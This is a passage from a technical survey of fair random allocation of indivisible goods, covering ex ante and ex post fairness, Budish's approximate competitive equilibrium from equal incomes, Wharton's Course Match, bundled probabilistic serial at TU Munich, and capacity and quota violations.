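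*Best of Both Worlds* therefore weakens EF1 and keeps ex ante efficiency. It starts from the table that maximises the product of the agents' expected values, which is also the market outcome under equal budgets when nobody has limits on their bundle. It then uses the nested groups of Budish and colleagues to make the draw. It sharpens their bound by showing that anyone who draws less than her expected value would exceed it if she also got the highest-ranked item that she had a chance of and missed. Above that item in her ranking, she has at least as many items as expected. Counting from the top of her ranking down to that item or any item below it, she falls short of the expected number by less than one. Her shortfall in value is therefore less than that item's value. Likewise, anyone who draws more than her expected value would fall below it if she lost one item.

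Every agent is therefore at most one item away from her proportional share. Envy also disappears if one item is removed from the envied bundle and one is added to the envious agent's. If Bob envies Ann, removing at most one of her items leaves a bundle worth no more to her than she expected. At the maximum product, any item Ann has a chance of getting is worth at least as large a share of her expected total as of Bob's. Her remaining items are therefore worth no more to Bob than he expected, and one more item is enough to bring his own bundle up to that value.

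It is unknown whether a lottery can always combine exact envy-freeness ex ante with EF1 and ordinary efficiency ex post. Aziz, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores*, still list the question as open, even with proportionality in place of envy-freeness. Such a lottery always exists when values can take only two levels, and also when preferences are *lexicographic*, meaning that each item outweighs all the lower-ranked ones together. Aziz proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a lottery over efficient EF1 assignments can implement a particular table.

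### Chores, stronger guarantees and limits on bundles

The main result of Aziz and colleagues is that ex ante envy-freeness and EF1 are also compatible when some items are chores, or are goods to some people and chores to others. For chores, EF1 also allows the removal of one chore from the envious person's own bundle. Separate lotteries for goods and chores can violate EF1. With one good and one chore, Ann might win the good while Bob gets the chore, and removing either item would not end his envy. A single coin toss that gives both items to the same person avoids this, because removing one item is then enough to end any envy.

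In larger cases with more chores than people, their method links the two lotteries in a similar way. It first bundles the items so that adding any chore to a bundle of goods makes the total unpleasant for everyone. An agent can get a bundle of goods only if she also gets a chore in the first round, or if nobody who wants that bundle gets a chore in that round. The hard part of the proof is showing that such a lottery can still give everyone the right probabilities.

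Kavitha and colleagues aim for EFX, which is stricter than EF1 because removing *any* item from the envied bundle must end the envy. For some lexicographic preferences, no lottery combines EFX with ex ante envy-freeness under all values that fit the rankings. Their method runs the eating algorithm for at most one unit of time, then hands out the remaining items so that anyone whom others envy has only one item. Every draw is efficient and satisfies EFX, and each agent's lottery is worth at least 9/10 as much to her as anyone else's. With $n \ge 20$ agents, this fraction improves to $1-2/(n+1)$.

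Other work sets a minimum share for each agent instead of limiting envy. An agent's *maximin share* is the most she could guarantee herself by dividing the items into one bundle per agent and receiving the one she values least. In the opening example it is 11 for both Ann and Bob, so the 13 against 11 split meets this minimum and the 15 against 9 split does not. For three agents, Babaioff and Frosh's *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) presents a lottery that is proportional ex ante and always gives everyone at least 9/10 of their maximin share.

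A course has many seats, but a student can take only one of them. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah show in *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* that a lottery under this limit can still be efficient and envy-free ex ante, with every draw meeting the two weaker standards from the joint paper. If everyone must also get nearly the same number of items, the paper's guarantee on proportional shares still holds, but its guarantee on envy after the draw does not.

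Limits on which items a person can receive together make it harder to combine efficiency with fairness. Kawase, Sumita and Yokoi, in *Random Assignment of Indivisible Goods under Constraints* (2023), prove that even with three students who may each take only one course per category, there are cases where no lottery is both ordinally efficient and envy-free for all values that fit the students' rankings.

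They also show that when bundles have limits, the table of probabilities no longer determines who envies whom, even before the draw. Suppose Ann has room for one item and Bob for two, and both prefer *a* to *b*. Ann has a one-half chance of *a*, and Bob has a one-half chance of each item. If a coin toss gives either *a* to Ann or both items to Bob, she does not envy him, because she could use only one of his items and would choose *a*, which she is equally likely to get herself. But the lottery could also give Ann *a* and Bob *b* on heads, and Bob *a* on tails. The probabilities are the same, but Ann now envies Bob, because he always gets an item she could use and she gets nothing half the time.

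## Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes

A table of probabilities does not show which courses a student gets together, so Budish's own answer to the course problem does not use one. In *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes* (A-CEEI), which he drafted in 2008 and published in 2011, students rank whole schedules in any order they like. Each student then gets a budget of artificial money and receives the best schedule she can afford, with course prices the same for everyone. The only randomness is in the small differences between budgets.

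Szilvia Pápai and others proved from 2001 onwards that when agents want several items each, dictatorships are essentially the only mechanisms that are both strategy-proof and efficient ex post. In a dictatorship, the first agent chooses all her items before the second chooses any, so if there are two diamonds and two rocks, the first agent takes both diamonds. Budish avoids this by giving up a little efficiency and a little strategy-proofness.

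By 2008 Michigan, Columbia, Yale and several other universities were already running auctions in which each student divides, say, 1,000 points among courses, and a course with $q$ seats goes to the $q$ highest bidders. Budish argues that these auctions treat the points like real money, as if students valued the ones they had left over. Suppose Alice bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 on courses A, B, C and D, in line with their value to her, and the lowest winning bids are 900, 250, 100 and 75. She wins nothing and keeps 1,000 worthless points, although she could have paid for A and C together. A-CEEI instead gives each student the best schedule within her budget at the final prices, so she never has to guess what a course will cost.

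### Why exactly equal budgets can fail

If budgets were exactly equal, market-clearing prices would give an envy-free assignment, as in the pseudo-market. Foley (1967) and Varian (1974) developed this idea for divisible goods. When items are indivisible, market-clearing prices may not exist.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing two diamonds and two rocks. Each may take two items, and both rank every bundle in the same order. If their budgets are equal, they buy the same bundle at any prices. If that bundle contains anything, both want an item of which there is only one. If it is empty, all four items are unsold, and the market clears only if all four are free. But then both would take the diamonds, so no prices clear the market.

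A small difference in budgets breaks the tie. Give Ann 1.02 and Bob 1. Either of these price lists clears the market exactly:

| | Big diamond | Small diamond | Pretty rock | Ugly rock | Ann buys | Bob buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Big diamond, ugly rock | Small diamond, pretty rock |
| Second list | 1.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0 | Big diamond, pretty rock | Small diamond, ugly rock |

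Ann's extra 0.02 lets her buy the big diamond but not both diamonds. If a coin toss decides who gets the larger budget, both people have the same chances before the toss.

### The definition and the existence theorem

With more students and courses, unequal budgets are not always enough, and Budish also allows some error in demand. Let $\Psi_i$ be the set of schedules that student $i$ is permitted to take, $u_i$ any function that represents her ranking of them, $q_a$ the number of seats in course $a$, and $M$ the number of courses. Prices $p^*$, budgets $b^*$ and schedules $x^*$ form an *(α, β)-approximate equilibrium* if they meet three conditions. Budgets lie between 1 and $1+\beta$. Each student has her best affordable schedule:

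$$x_i^* \text{ maximises } u_i(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in\Psi_i \ \text{ and }\ p^*\cdot x \le b_i^* .$$

And the market clears up to an error of α:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_a z_a^2}\;\le\;\alpha, \qquad z_a=\begin{cases}\sum_i x_{ia}^*-q_a & \text{if } p_a^*>0,\\[2pt] \max\big(\sum_i x_{ia}^*-q_a,\,0\big) & \text{if } p_a^*=0.\end{cases}$$

An empty seat counts as an error only if the course has a positive price, because nobody wants an empty seat in a free course.

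Budish proves that for every $\beta>0$, however small, there is an equilibrium with

$$\alpha=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma M}}{2}, \qquad \sigma\le\min(2k,M),$$

where $k$ is the largest number of courses a student may take. The number σ is the largest jump that one student's demand can make, as a squared distance. A student who swaps five courses for five others changes ten entries by one each, so her jump is 10.

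In one semester at Harvard Business School, $k=5$ and $M=50$, so the bound is $\sqrt{500}/2\approx 11.2$. It limits the Euclidean distance across all 50 courses, so the error could be 11 seats in one course or three seats in each of 13 courses. The largest possible total is 75 seats out of about 4,500, with errors of two seats in each of 25 courses and one seat in each of the other 25. The bound does not grow with the number of students or seats, so the error is a small share of the total in a large school. Other mechanisms limit the excess course by course, to $k-1$ seats in each.

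The bound is small only because a student takes at most one seat in each course. If some agent wanted either every unit of every good or nothing, σ would be very large, and leaving everything unsold could give an error below the bound.

### How the proof works

As in the existence proof for the pseudo-market, Budish starts from a rule that adjusts prices according to excess demand and looks for prices that the rule leaves unchanged. But demand for whole schedules jumps as prices change, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply directly. When the price of a schedule rises from 999 to 1,001, a student with a budget of 1,000 drops it. If every student has that budget and the same tastes, they all drop it together, but if their budgets are 1,000, 1,002, 1,004 and so on, they drop it one at a time as the price rises.

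Demand can change only when prices cross a surface on which some student's budget exactly pays for some schedule. Budish shifts each surface by a tiny amount so that no two coincide and no more than $M$ meet at any point, just as a fourth plane placed at random in ordinary space will miss the point where three others meet. He then smooths the adjustment rule by allowing averages of its values at nearby prices. Kakutani's theorem, applied to the smoothed rule, gives prices $p^*$ near which some weighted average of the students' demands clears the market exactly.

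Near $p^*$, at most $M$ students are on the edge between two schedules. Let $v_j$ be the change in total demand when student $j$ switches, so that $\|v_j\|^2\le\sigma$. Exact clearing would need student $j$ to make some fraction $t_j$ of her switch, which is impossible, since she must switch completely or not at all. But suppose each student on the edge switches independently with probability $t_j$. The average error in each course is then zero, and the average squared error is

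$$\sum_j t_j(1-t_j)\,\|v_j\|^2\;\le\;M\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\sigma .$$

Some combination of switches does at least as well as the average, so its error is at most $\sqrt{\sigma M}/2$. Tiny changes to the budgets of the students on the edge make each of them buy the schedule that this combination gives them. Budish derives the same bound geometrically, as half the diagonal of an $M$-dimensional cube with sides of length $\sqrt\sigma$. His full proof also covers free courses and students on the edge between several schedules.

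The bound is tight. Budish's example has four students and four courses with two seats each. Each student's favourite schedule is a different set of three courses, and her second choice is the remaining course alone. At certain prices, each student can only just afford her favourite. If all four buy their favourites, every course is one seat over. If all four buy their second choices, every course is one seat short. If one student buys her favourite and the others buy their second choices, three courses are exactly full and the fourth is empty. In every combination the distance from exact clearing is 2, which equals the bound, $\sqrt{4\cdot4}/2$. Budish considers such preferences unrealistic and hopes for smaller errors in practice.

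### Fairness and efficiency after the draw

Nearly equal budgets limit envy. Suppose Ann's schedule has $k'$ courses and Bob envies her even after the removal of any one of them. Then he cannot afford any of the $k'$ shortened schedules, or he would have bought one. Between them these schedules contain each of Ann's courses $k'-1$ times, so

$$(k'-1)\,b_{\text{Ann}}\;\ge\;(k'-1)\,p^*\!\cdot x_{\text{Ann}}\;>\;k'\,b_{\text{Bob}} .$$

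Ann's budget would have to be more than $k'/(k'-1)$ times Bob's, and this ratio is at least $k/(k-1)$. If $\beta<1/(k-1)$, no two budgets differ by that much, so the assignment satisfies EF1. With five courses per student, budgets may differ by any amount under 25 per cent.

Budish also introduced the maximin share, which an agent could secure by dividing the items into bundles and choosing last. An exact equilibrium with equal budgets would guarantee everyone this share. A-CEEI guarantees each agent a little less, the share she could secure if there were one more agent. Suppose Ann, one of $N$ students, divides all the seats into $N+1$ permissible schedules. If she could afford none of them, each would cost more than 1, and together they would cost more than $N+1$. But at A-CEEI prices all the seats together cost at most about as much as the students' combined budgets, $N(1+\beta)$, which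 is less than $N+1$ when $\beta<1/N$.

This guarantee can be weak for two agents. In the example with diamonds and rocks, dividing the items into three bundles leaves the two rocks as the worst bundle, so the general guarantee is only a pair of rocks. A sharper version of the theorem guarantees each agent a diamond, though the agent with the small diamond may also get the ugly rock, as in the second price list above.

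The assignment is ex post efficient if one counts only the seats that students receive, by the same cost argument as for the pseudo-market, but some seats that students would pay for can stay empty. The lottery over budgets can also be ordinally inefficient. When each student gets one item, A-CEEI coincides with random serial dictatorship, and *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* gives an example of this inefficiency with larger bundles.

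### Strategy-proofness in the large

As in the pseudo-market, a student can sometimes gain from a false report that moves the prices. Eduardo Azevedo and Budish gave *strategy-proofness in the large* its current, exact definition in 2019. The definition assumes that the other participants' reports are independent draws from a distribution in which every report is possible. For any such distribution and any ε > 0, truth-telling must come within ε of the best possible expected payoff once there are enough participants.

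A-CEEI meets this standard. In a very large market one student has no influence on prices, and her budget is random, so she can do no better than report her true preferences and let the mechanism buy her favourite schedule among those she can afford. The standard is mild, but all the course-allocation mechanisms that universities were using in 2008 failed it. Harvard Business School, for example, used a draft in which a computer picked one course at a time for each student, reversing the order of students after every round. However large the school, a student who ranked a favourite but unpopular course first would waste an early pick on a course that never filled.

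The formal guarantee means little at realistic sizes, as Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) concede in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*. The theorem requires far more students than there are possible reports, and a report is a ranking of all schedules. If each student takes five of fifty courses, there are 2,118,760 possible schedules and vastly more ways to rank them.

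### Finding the prices

The existence proof does not show how to find the prices, and probably no method can find them quickly in every case. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proved that finding an A-CEEI is PPAD-complete, even for a computer that could work out each student's best schedule instantly. Every search problem in the class PPAD has a solution, but the general method for finding it follows a path that may be enormously long. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game is equally hard. Rubinstein later showed that finding an A-CEEI remains PPAD-complete when budgets may differ by a constant proportion.

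These results concern the worst case. Othman, Budish and Sandholm (2010) wrote a heuristic search that worked on simulated schools. At each step it considers adjusting all prices in proportion to excess demand or adjusting a single price. It rejects any prices that would reproduce a recent pattern of demand. This rule, called tabu search, prevents cycling. The search then moves to the remaining candidate with the smallest error, even if that error is larger than the current one.

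Budish's 2008 draft applies an early version of the search to data on 916 Harvard Business School students from 2005–06. For 456 of them he had both the rankings they submitted to the school's draft and the rankings they had given in a survey a few days before, which he took as their true preferences. He ran the mechanism 100 times for each semester, with different random budgets:

| | Autumn | Spring |
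|---|---|---|
| Courses | 50 | 47 |
| Theoretical bound on the error | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Largest error in 100 runs | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Average number of seats in error | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Average rank of a student's courses, A-CEEI | 4.24 | 4.44 |
| Average rank if everyone were truthful in the school's draft | 4.09 | 4.40 |

The random differences in budgets had little effect on students' outcomes under A-CEEI. About half of the students did equally well in all 100 runs, whereas under random serial dictatorship more than 80 per cent had best and worst outcomes over 20 ranks apart. A-CEEI also gave a better distribution of average ranks than the school's draft as students actually played it.

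A-CEEI did slightly worse than a draft with truthful students, and an example shows why. Suppose a student's four favourite courses are unpopular and her fifth is in great demand. Under A-CEEI the first four are free, so she can spend her whole budget on the fifth and take it from someone who ranks it higher. In a truthful draft she would ask for the fifth too late to get it. But in a real draft she would foresee this and ask for it first, so a school cannot choose to run a truthful draft.

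The comparison relies on simplifying assumptions. Budish had no data on complements or on how strongly students preferred one course to another, so he assumed that they cared only about the average rank of their courses. He also assumed that they would report their preferences truthfully under A-CEEI.

### Can students report their preferences?

A-CEEI finds the best schedule for the preferences a student reports, but nobody can rank millions of schedules by hand. Budish and Judd Kessler tested whether people could report their preferences accurately enough in a simpler language. Market experiments usually assign participants artificial preferences, but *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) used participants' real preferences over courses. According to *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?* (Budish and Kessler, 2017), participants reported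 "accurately enough" for the mechanism to improve efficiency and fairness, but their mistakes still did meaningful harm. The results persuaded the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, to replace its auction.

Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe the new system in *Course Match*. Students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract up to 200 points for any pair of courses. For example, a student can add a bonus for taking entrepreneurship and venture capital together, or a penalty if they want only one of them. The designers rejected adjustments for sets of three or more courses as too complicated. Before submitting, students see their top schedules in order, so they can notice when their numbers do not match what they want.

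### Course Match at Wharton

Wharton has about 1,700 MBA students and up to 350 courses a semester. Second-year students get a base budget of 5,000 tokens and first-year students get less. Random supplements of at most 80 tokens, or 1.6 per cent, break ties among second-year students. The school could not use A-CEEI as it stood, because some classrooms would be too full. Course Match therefore works in three stages:

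1. The heuristic search looks for prices with a small error. In December 2013 this took seven servers 48 hours, in which they solved 4.5 billion optimisation problems, each finding one student's best schedule at one list of prices.
2. The system takes the course that exceeds its maximum capacity by the most and raises its price until the excess falls by half. It repeats this until no course is over its maximum.
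3. Higher prices leave empty seats in popular courses, so students in turn get 10 per cent more budget, which they can spend only on courses with empty seats. Second-year students go first, and within each year those with the smallest random supplements go first.

Each server ran all three stages separately, and the administrators preferred the result that left the least value in empty seats:

| | Squared error from courses over capacity | Squared error from courses under capacity | Seats in error | Value of empty seats, share of total |
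|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 47 | 56 | 42 | 0.54% |
| After stage 2 | 0 | 202 | 86 | 1.13% |
| After stage 3 | 0 | 17 | 13 | 0.02% |

The theorem allows a squared error of up to 1,404 here. The school had to rerun the search in less time because of late changes to the course list. The final assignment left 0.07 per cent of the value unused.

The designers also considered dropping students at random from overfull courses. They rejected this because it could remove the students who wanted a course most, and the school could no longer promise everyone the best schedule they could afford. The extra budget in stage 3 makes budgets less equal, but it does not break EF1 among second-year students. No such student can spend more than about 5,590 tokens, which is less than 12 per cent above the smallest budget. EF1 allows a gap of up to 1/7, or 14 per cent, even with eight courses, the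 most anyone requested that spring.

Nobody knows how much envy the old auction produced, because students bid strategically. Budish, Cachon and colleagues therefore compared who got the most expensive courses. In autumn 2012, under the auction, 32 per cent of second-year students got none of the 20 most expensive courses and 5 per cent got three or more. A year later, under Course Match, the figures were 13 per cent and zero.

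The share of students who gave one of the top two scores for satisfaction with their schedules rose from 45 to 64 per cent between 2013 and 2014, and the share who rated the system as fair rose from 28 to 65 per cent. Some of this improvement may reflect how unpopular the auction had become, because the surveys compare different years and approval of the auction's effectiveness had already fallen from 43 per cent in 2010 to 24 per cent in 2013. Still, Wharton ran Course Match successfully in all six semesters up to early 2016.

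### A faster search, and a way to cheat

Budish, Gao and colleagues replaced the search with a much faster one. They always adjust all prices together, even when this temporarily increases the error. At each step they also choose small changes to the students' budgets that bring demand as close as possible to supply. The existence proof also uses small budget changes, to move students who are on the edge between two schedules from one to the other.

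On data from a law school with about 500 students and 125 classes, the new algorithm found prices with no error in under a minute, while the older one had not done so after four hours. The new algorithm reached zero error on every real problem the researchers tried, including business schools with several thousand students, and solved the largest in under an hour on an ordinary laptop. No theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists, but when the algorithm finds one, the second and third stages of Course Match are unnecessary. Cognomos, a course-allocation company whose founding directors include Budish and Othman, uses a variant commercially.

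Choosing budgets after seeing students' reports creates a new risk that a student might influence her own budget. The researchers first required that no student envy anyone who had a smaller initial random budget. This condition, *envy-freeness but for tie-breaking*, implies strategy-proofness in the large. Roughly, in a large market a student who copies another student's report gets that student's prospects, which she has no reason to prefer to her own.

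The algorithm was fast enough for researchers to test incentives directly by simulating a student who adjusts her reported course values step by step and keeps any change that helps. The simulations found few or no reliable ways to gain from misreporting at two of three schools. At the third, they found a simple one that the researchers had failed to predict in over a year of work.

The weakness comes from free courses. Suppose Ann's schedule includes a free course she loves, and Bob, whose initial budget is smaller, has a popular seminar. Ann would not trade schedules with Bob, since she would lose the free course. But if she reports that the free course is worth little to her, she appears to envy Bob, and the algorithm has to rule out that outcome. She risks nothing by misreporting, because the free course has room for her anyway.

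The fix is to compare Ann's schedule with every schedule she could make from Bob's courses and the free ones. Her preference for Bob's seminar plus the free course then already counts when she reports truthfully, so she gains nothing from the lie. Under this stronger condition, called *contested* envy-freeness but for tie-breaking, successful manipulations became fairly hard to find.

The experiments tested only simple lies, in which the simulated student changed the values of single courses. The researchers first screened each lie with as few as five random draws, then checked every promising one with at least 100. Real students could think of more complicated lies, but they would also know less about the market than the simulated student did. The experiments also assume that the reports students submitted were their true preferences.

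*Dynamic Combinatorial Assignment* finds that the clearing errors of a plain A-CEEI compound quickly when the market is repeated over many periods. It therefore constructs random budgets for which the market clears exactly on average.

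## Allowing small violations of capacities and quotas

Suppose there is one copy each of three items, a, b and c. Ann wants a and b, Bob wants b and c, and Carl wants a and c. A single item is useless to all of them. If each person has a one-half chance of getting their pair, each item is assigned once on average, so the probabilities respect the capacities. But no lottery can produce these probabilities without exceeding a capacity in some draws, because any two of the pairs share an item. Each draw can therefore give at most one person their pair, while the probabilities imply an average of one and a half people.

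Allowing one extra copy of each item solves the problem. The lottery serves one randomly chosen person half the time and two randomly chosen people the other half. Each person's chance is then 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2, and no draw uses more than one extra copy of one item. A course can often absorb this excess by adding a chair, so it matters how large the excess can become.

### Probabilities for whole bundles

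In this problem, the table of probabilities needs a column for each bundle instead of each item. With such a table, a student can also value a lecture and its laboratory class as a pair. But each item's capacity applies to the set of columns for bundles that contain it. The column for {a, b} is in both a's set and b's set, so the two sets cross each other as well as the agents' rows, and the structure is not a bihierarchy.

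Let $x_{iB}$ be the probability that agent $i$ gets bundle $B$, and let $q_a$ be the number of units of item $a$. The empty bundle counts as a bundle, so the conditions are

$$\sum_B x_{iB}=1 \ \text{ for every agent } i, \qquad \sum_i\sum_{B\ni a}x_{iB}\le q_a \ \text{ for every item } a .$$

The main theorem of *Assignment problems with complementarities* (Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra, 2016) covers bundles of at most $k$ items. Every table that satisfies these conditions is the average of a lottery in which each agent gets exactly one bundle and no draw exceeds any item's capacity by more than $k-1$ units. With $k=1$ there is no excess, which is the familiar result for agents who each get one item. With $k=2$ the excess is at most one unit, and the example of Ann, Bob and Carl shows that no smaller bound would hold. If students take up to five courses each, a course can be at most four seats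 over capacity.

### Why the excess is at most k − 1

The proof in the working paper, *One-Sided Matching with Limited Complementarities* (2014), has two parts. The first part finds a single good allocation, by adapting a result that Király, Lau and Singh published in 2012. Give every pair of agent and bundle any weight $u_{iB}$, positive or negative. Then some allocation exceeds each capacity by at most $k-1$ and has at least as much total weight as the table:

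$$\sum_{i,B}u_{iB}\,\overline{x}_{iB}\;\ge\;\sum_{i,B}u_{iB}\,x_{iB}.$$

The following procedure finds it:

1. Among all tables that satisfy the conditions, find a corner with the largest total weight.
2. Fix every entry that is 0 or 1, and subtract the units already handed out from the capacities.
3. If only fractions remain, find an item that would be at most $k-1$ units over its remaining capacity even if every remaining bundle containing it were handed out. Drop that item's capacity condition.
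4. Solve the smaller problem again, and repeat until every entry is 0 or 1.

The total weight never falls, because the table from one round still qualifies in the next. Dropping a capacity condition is safe because entries fixed at 0 stay there, so the item can never exceed its capacity by more than step 3 allows. In the opening example, handing out both pairs that contain a would use two copies of a, one more than its capacity, so the procedure can drop the condition on a.

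Step 3 always finds an item. At a corner, the number of non-zero entries equals the number of independent conditions that hold exactly. Suppose no item qualified. Then for each remaining item, with remaining capacity $q'_a$, at least $q'_a+k$ of the fractional entries would have bundles containing it. Give each fractional entry $x$ one point, and divide the point among the conditions it appears in: $x$ to the agent's condition and $(1-x)/k$ to the condition of each item in the bundle. A bundle has at most $k$ items, so this uses at most one point. Each agent's condition receives exactly one point, because her probabilities sum to one. An item's condition that holds exactly receives

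$$\frac1k\big(\text{number of entries}-q'_a\big)\;\ge\;\frac1k\big(q'_a+k-q'_a\big)=1 .$$

So there are at least as many fractional entries as conditions that hold exactly. The two numbers can be equal only if every remaining bundle has exactly $k$ items and all the conditions on those items hold exactly. In that case, the items' conditions add up to $k$ times the sum of the agents' conditions, so the conditions are not independent. Either way, there are more non-zero entries than independent conditions that hold exactly, which is impossible at a corner.

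The second part of the proof shows that the table is an average of allocations that exceed capacities by at most $k-1$, so a lottery over those allocations can implement it. If it were not such an average, it would lie outside the polytope with those allocations as corners, and a flat surface would separate the two. Then, under some weights, the table would have a larger total than every one of those allocations, which the first part rules out.

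This argument does not construct the lottery, but Nguyen and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds one as close to the table as the designer likes. The algorithm keeps a list of allocations and finds the weighted average of them that is nearest to the table. It then uses the rounding procedure to add an allocation in the direction of the remaining gap. Each round shrinks the gap by at least a constant factor.

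### Holding seats in reserve

If a capacity is strict, the designer can run the whole method with $k-1$ fewer units of each item. With $k=5$, a course with 30 seats is treated as having 26, so a draw that exceeds 26 by four still fits the room.

The reserve has a cost. Merting (2019), in *Mechanism Design for Combinatorial Allocation Problems without Quasilinear Utilities*, shows that the largest total value a table can achieve falls to no less than

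$$1-\frac{k-1}{q_{\min}}$$

of its former level, where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest capacity. One way to see this is to multiply everybody's chance of every bundle by this factor and give them nothing the rest of the time. The resulting table already fits the reduced capacities. With five courses per student and at least 30 seats in every course, the loss is at most 13 per cent. It will often be smaller, because the reserve matters only in courses that would otherwise fill up.

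### Eating and buying whole bundles

A designer can now choose probabilities for bundles much as for single items. In *bundled probabilistic serial*, each agent eats shares of her favourite bundle. When an item runs out, every bundle containing it becomes unavailable, and the agents eating those bundles move on to their next choices. In the opening example, two people are eating each item, so all three items run out at time 1/2 and everyone gets their pair with probability 1/2.

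Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting table is ordinally efficient and envy-free ex ante, and that the rule is weakly strategy-proof. These properties apply to rankings of whole bundles. Earlier extensions of the eating rule to several items per person compared lotteries by counting single items, which can be misleading. Suppose an agent values two copies of a at 6, one copy each of a and b at 5, and two copies of b at 2. Lottery A gives her two copies of a or two copies of b, with equal chances. Lottery B gives her one of each with probability 0.99 and two copies of b otherwise. She gets one copy of a on average from A and 0.99 from B, so A ranks higher by item count, even though A is worth 4 to her and B is worth 4.97.

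*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* points out that the rule does not guarantee against envy after the draw. If Ann and Bob both want {a, b} most and there is one copy of each item, each gets a half share of the bundle, and a coin toss can give one of them both items and the other nothing. If the loser also values each item on its own, removing one item from the winner's bundle does not end the envy, so the assignment is not EF1.

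In the bundled pseudo-market, agents buy probability shares of whole bundles, and a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices. If everyone has a budget of 1 and each item costs 1, Ann's pair costs 2, so she buys a 1/2 chance of getting it. Unlike in A-CEEI, an agent can mix bundles in any proportions, so her demand changes smoothly enough for standard existence theorems to apply. As in the earlier pseudo-market, the outcome is efficient and envy-free ex ante. But agents must put a value on each bundle, whereas in A-CEEI they only have to rank them.

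Nguyen and colleagues also propose maximising a weighted sum of the agents' reported values directly, on the condition that nobody prefers another agent's row:

$$\sum_B u_{iB}\,x_{iB}\;\ge\;\sum_B u_{iB}\,x_{jB}\quad\text{for all agents } i \text{ and } j .$$

This condition is linear, so a computer can find the best table quickly. It also removes the obvious incentive to exaggerate, because an agent can no longer get her favourite bundle just by claiming an enormous value for it. Under this condition, imitating someone else brings almost no gain in a large market, for the same reason as in the faster version of A-CEEI. The proof needs the best table to be unique, which small changes to the weights can ensure.

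### Two ways to measure the excess

A-CEEI's bound covers all courses together, while the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues limits each course separately, so the two are hard to compare. In the Harvard example, A-CEEI's bound allowed an error of 11 seats in one course but no more than 75 seats overall. The bundled mechanisms can't put any course more than four seats over capacity, but their theorem alone does not rule out all 50 courses being four seats over, a total of 200 seats.

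A limit on how far each course can exceed its capacity is more useful for planning seats than A-CEEI's bound. To be sure of not exceeding capacity, a designer would have to hold back 11 seats in every course under A-CEEI's bound, but only four under the $k-1$ theorem. However, the $k-1$ theorem allows a draw to leave popular courses half empty, whereas A-CEEI's bound does not. In the opening example, a coin toss that serves either all three people or nobody satisfies the theorem's guarantee.

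### Tutor groups in Munich

The Technical University of Munich has used bundled probabilistic serial to place students in tutor groups, as Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu (2018) report in *Assigning Course Schedules*. Students in their first semesters take three or four large lecture courses, each with dozens of small weekly tutor groups. They care mostly about the timetable as a whole, and much prefer two groups in the morning and one after lunch on the same day to three groups on three days.

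A student in the winter term could have more than 700,000 possible bundles, too many to rank by hand. Students instead marked the times when they were free, weighted the days of the week from 1 to 5 and set minimum breaks. The software then ranked the bundles, favouring few days on campus, short gaps and a lunch break of about an hour. Students saw the 30 highest-ranked bundles and could reorder them. Merting argues that Wharton's method of scoring single courses and pairs would not work here, because the value of a tutor group depends on everything else in the student's schedule that day.

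Merting compares the results with a simulation of first-come, first-served registration, which the university had used before. The simulation puts the same students in a million random orders, and each student takes her best bundle that still has room.

| | Summer 2017 | Winter 2017–18 | Winter 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,415 | 1,736 | 1,683 |
| Tutor groups | 67 | 66 | 68 |
| Average chance of getting a bundle, eating rule | 76.8% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
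| Average chance of getting a bundle, random order | 76.7% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Average rank of bundle received, eating rule | 2.20 | 1.97 | 2.55 |
| Average rank of bundle received, random order | 2.21 | 1.98 | 2.57 |
| Students whom another student's lottery would suit better, random order | 381 | 451 | 491 |

The last row counts students who would prefer another student's lottery under any utilities that fit their ranking. The eating rule had no such students, which Merting sees as its main advantage. But the counts do not show how much each student would gain from a swap, and since the two methods gave almost the same chances and ranks, much of the envy was probably slight.

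Theory predicts this similarity in large markets. Che and Kojima proved in 2010 that, when each agent gets one item, the eating rule and random serial dictatorship converge as the number of copies grows. Nguyen and colleagues extended the proof to bundles.

The excess was also small. A bundle had at most four groups, so the theorem allowed up to three extra students per group. In the lottery for summer 2017, on average 5.36 of the 67 groups were one student over capacity, 0.64 were two over and 0.07 were three over. The organisers knew in advance that this could happen, and none of them objected. The eating step took a fraction of a second and the lottery took between six and thirty minutes.

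After the first winter term, 169 of the 1,736 students answered a survey, in which 63 per cent preferred the new system and 37 per cent preferred first-come, first-served. About 60 per cent thought the new system was fair and 22 per cent disagreed. Some students thought registration by speed was fairer because people who made an effort to be early got better places. About 10 per cent admitted to hiding some of their favourite times and 28 per cent to hiding some of their least favourite, so the reported preferences behind the comparison are not entirely accurate. With so few answers, the survey is weak evidence about the other students.

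### Quotas that overlap

Group quotas at a school raise the same problem even when each student gets only one place. In a footnote example from Budish and colleagues, a school may admit at most 60 white students and at most 55 male students. The expected assignment sends it 40.5 white male students, 14.5 black male students and 19.5 white female students. Both quotas are exactly full, and the two groups overlap without either containing the other.

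They replace the set of all white students with two sets, one of white male students and one of white female students. The first lies inside the set of male students and the second does not overlap it, so the sets form a hierarchy. By the Rounding Theorem, every draw then has exactly 55 male students, 40 or 41 white male students and 19 or 20 white female students. A draw with 41 and 20 has 61 white students, one over the quota.

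A draw can exceed the quota of 60 white students by at most one, because each of the two parts rounds up by less than one and their sum is therefore less than two over. If the quota is strict, the designer can plan for 59, and no draw will exceed 60.

The same method works with more characteristics. A designer can sort students into *types*, such as poor girls from the north of a city, and have the lottery round the number of each type at each school. A quota that covers $m$ types is then violated by at most $m-1$ students.

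### Letting students choose in turn

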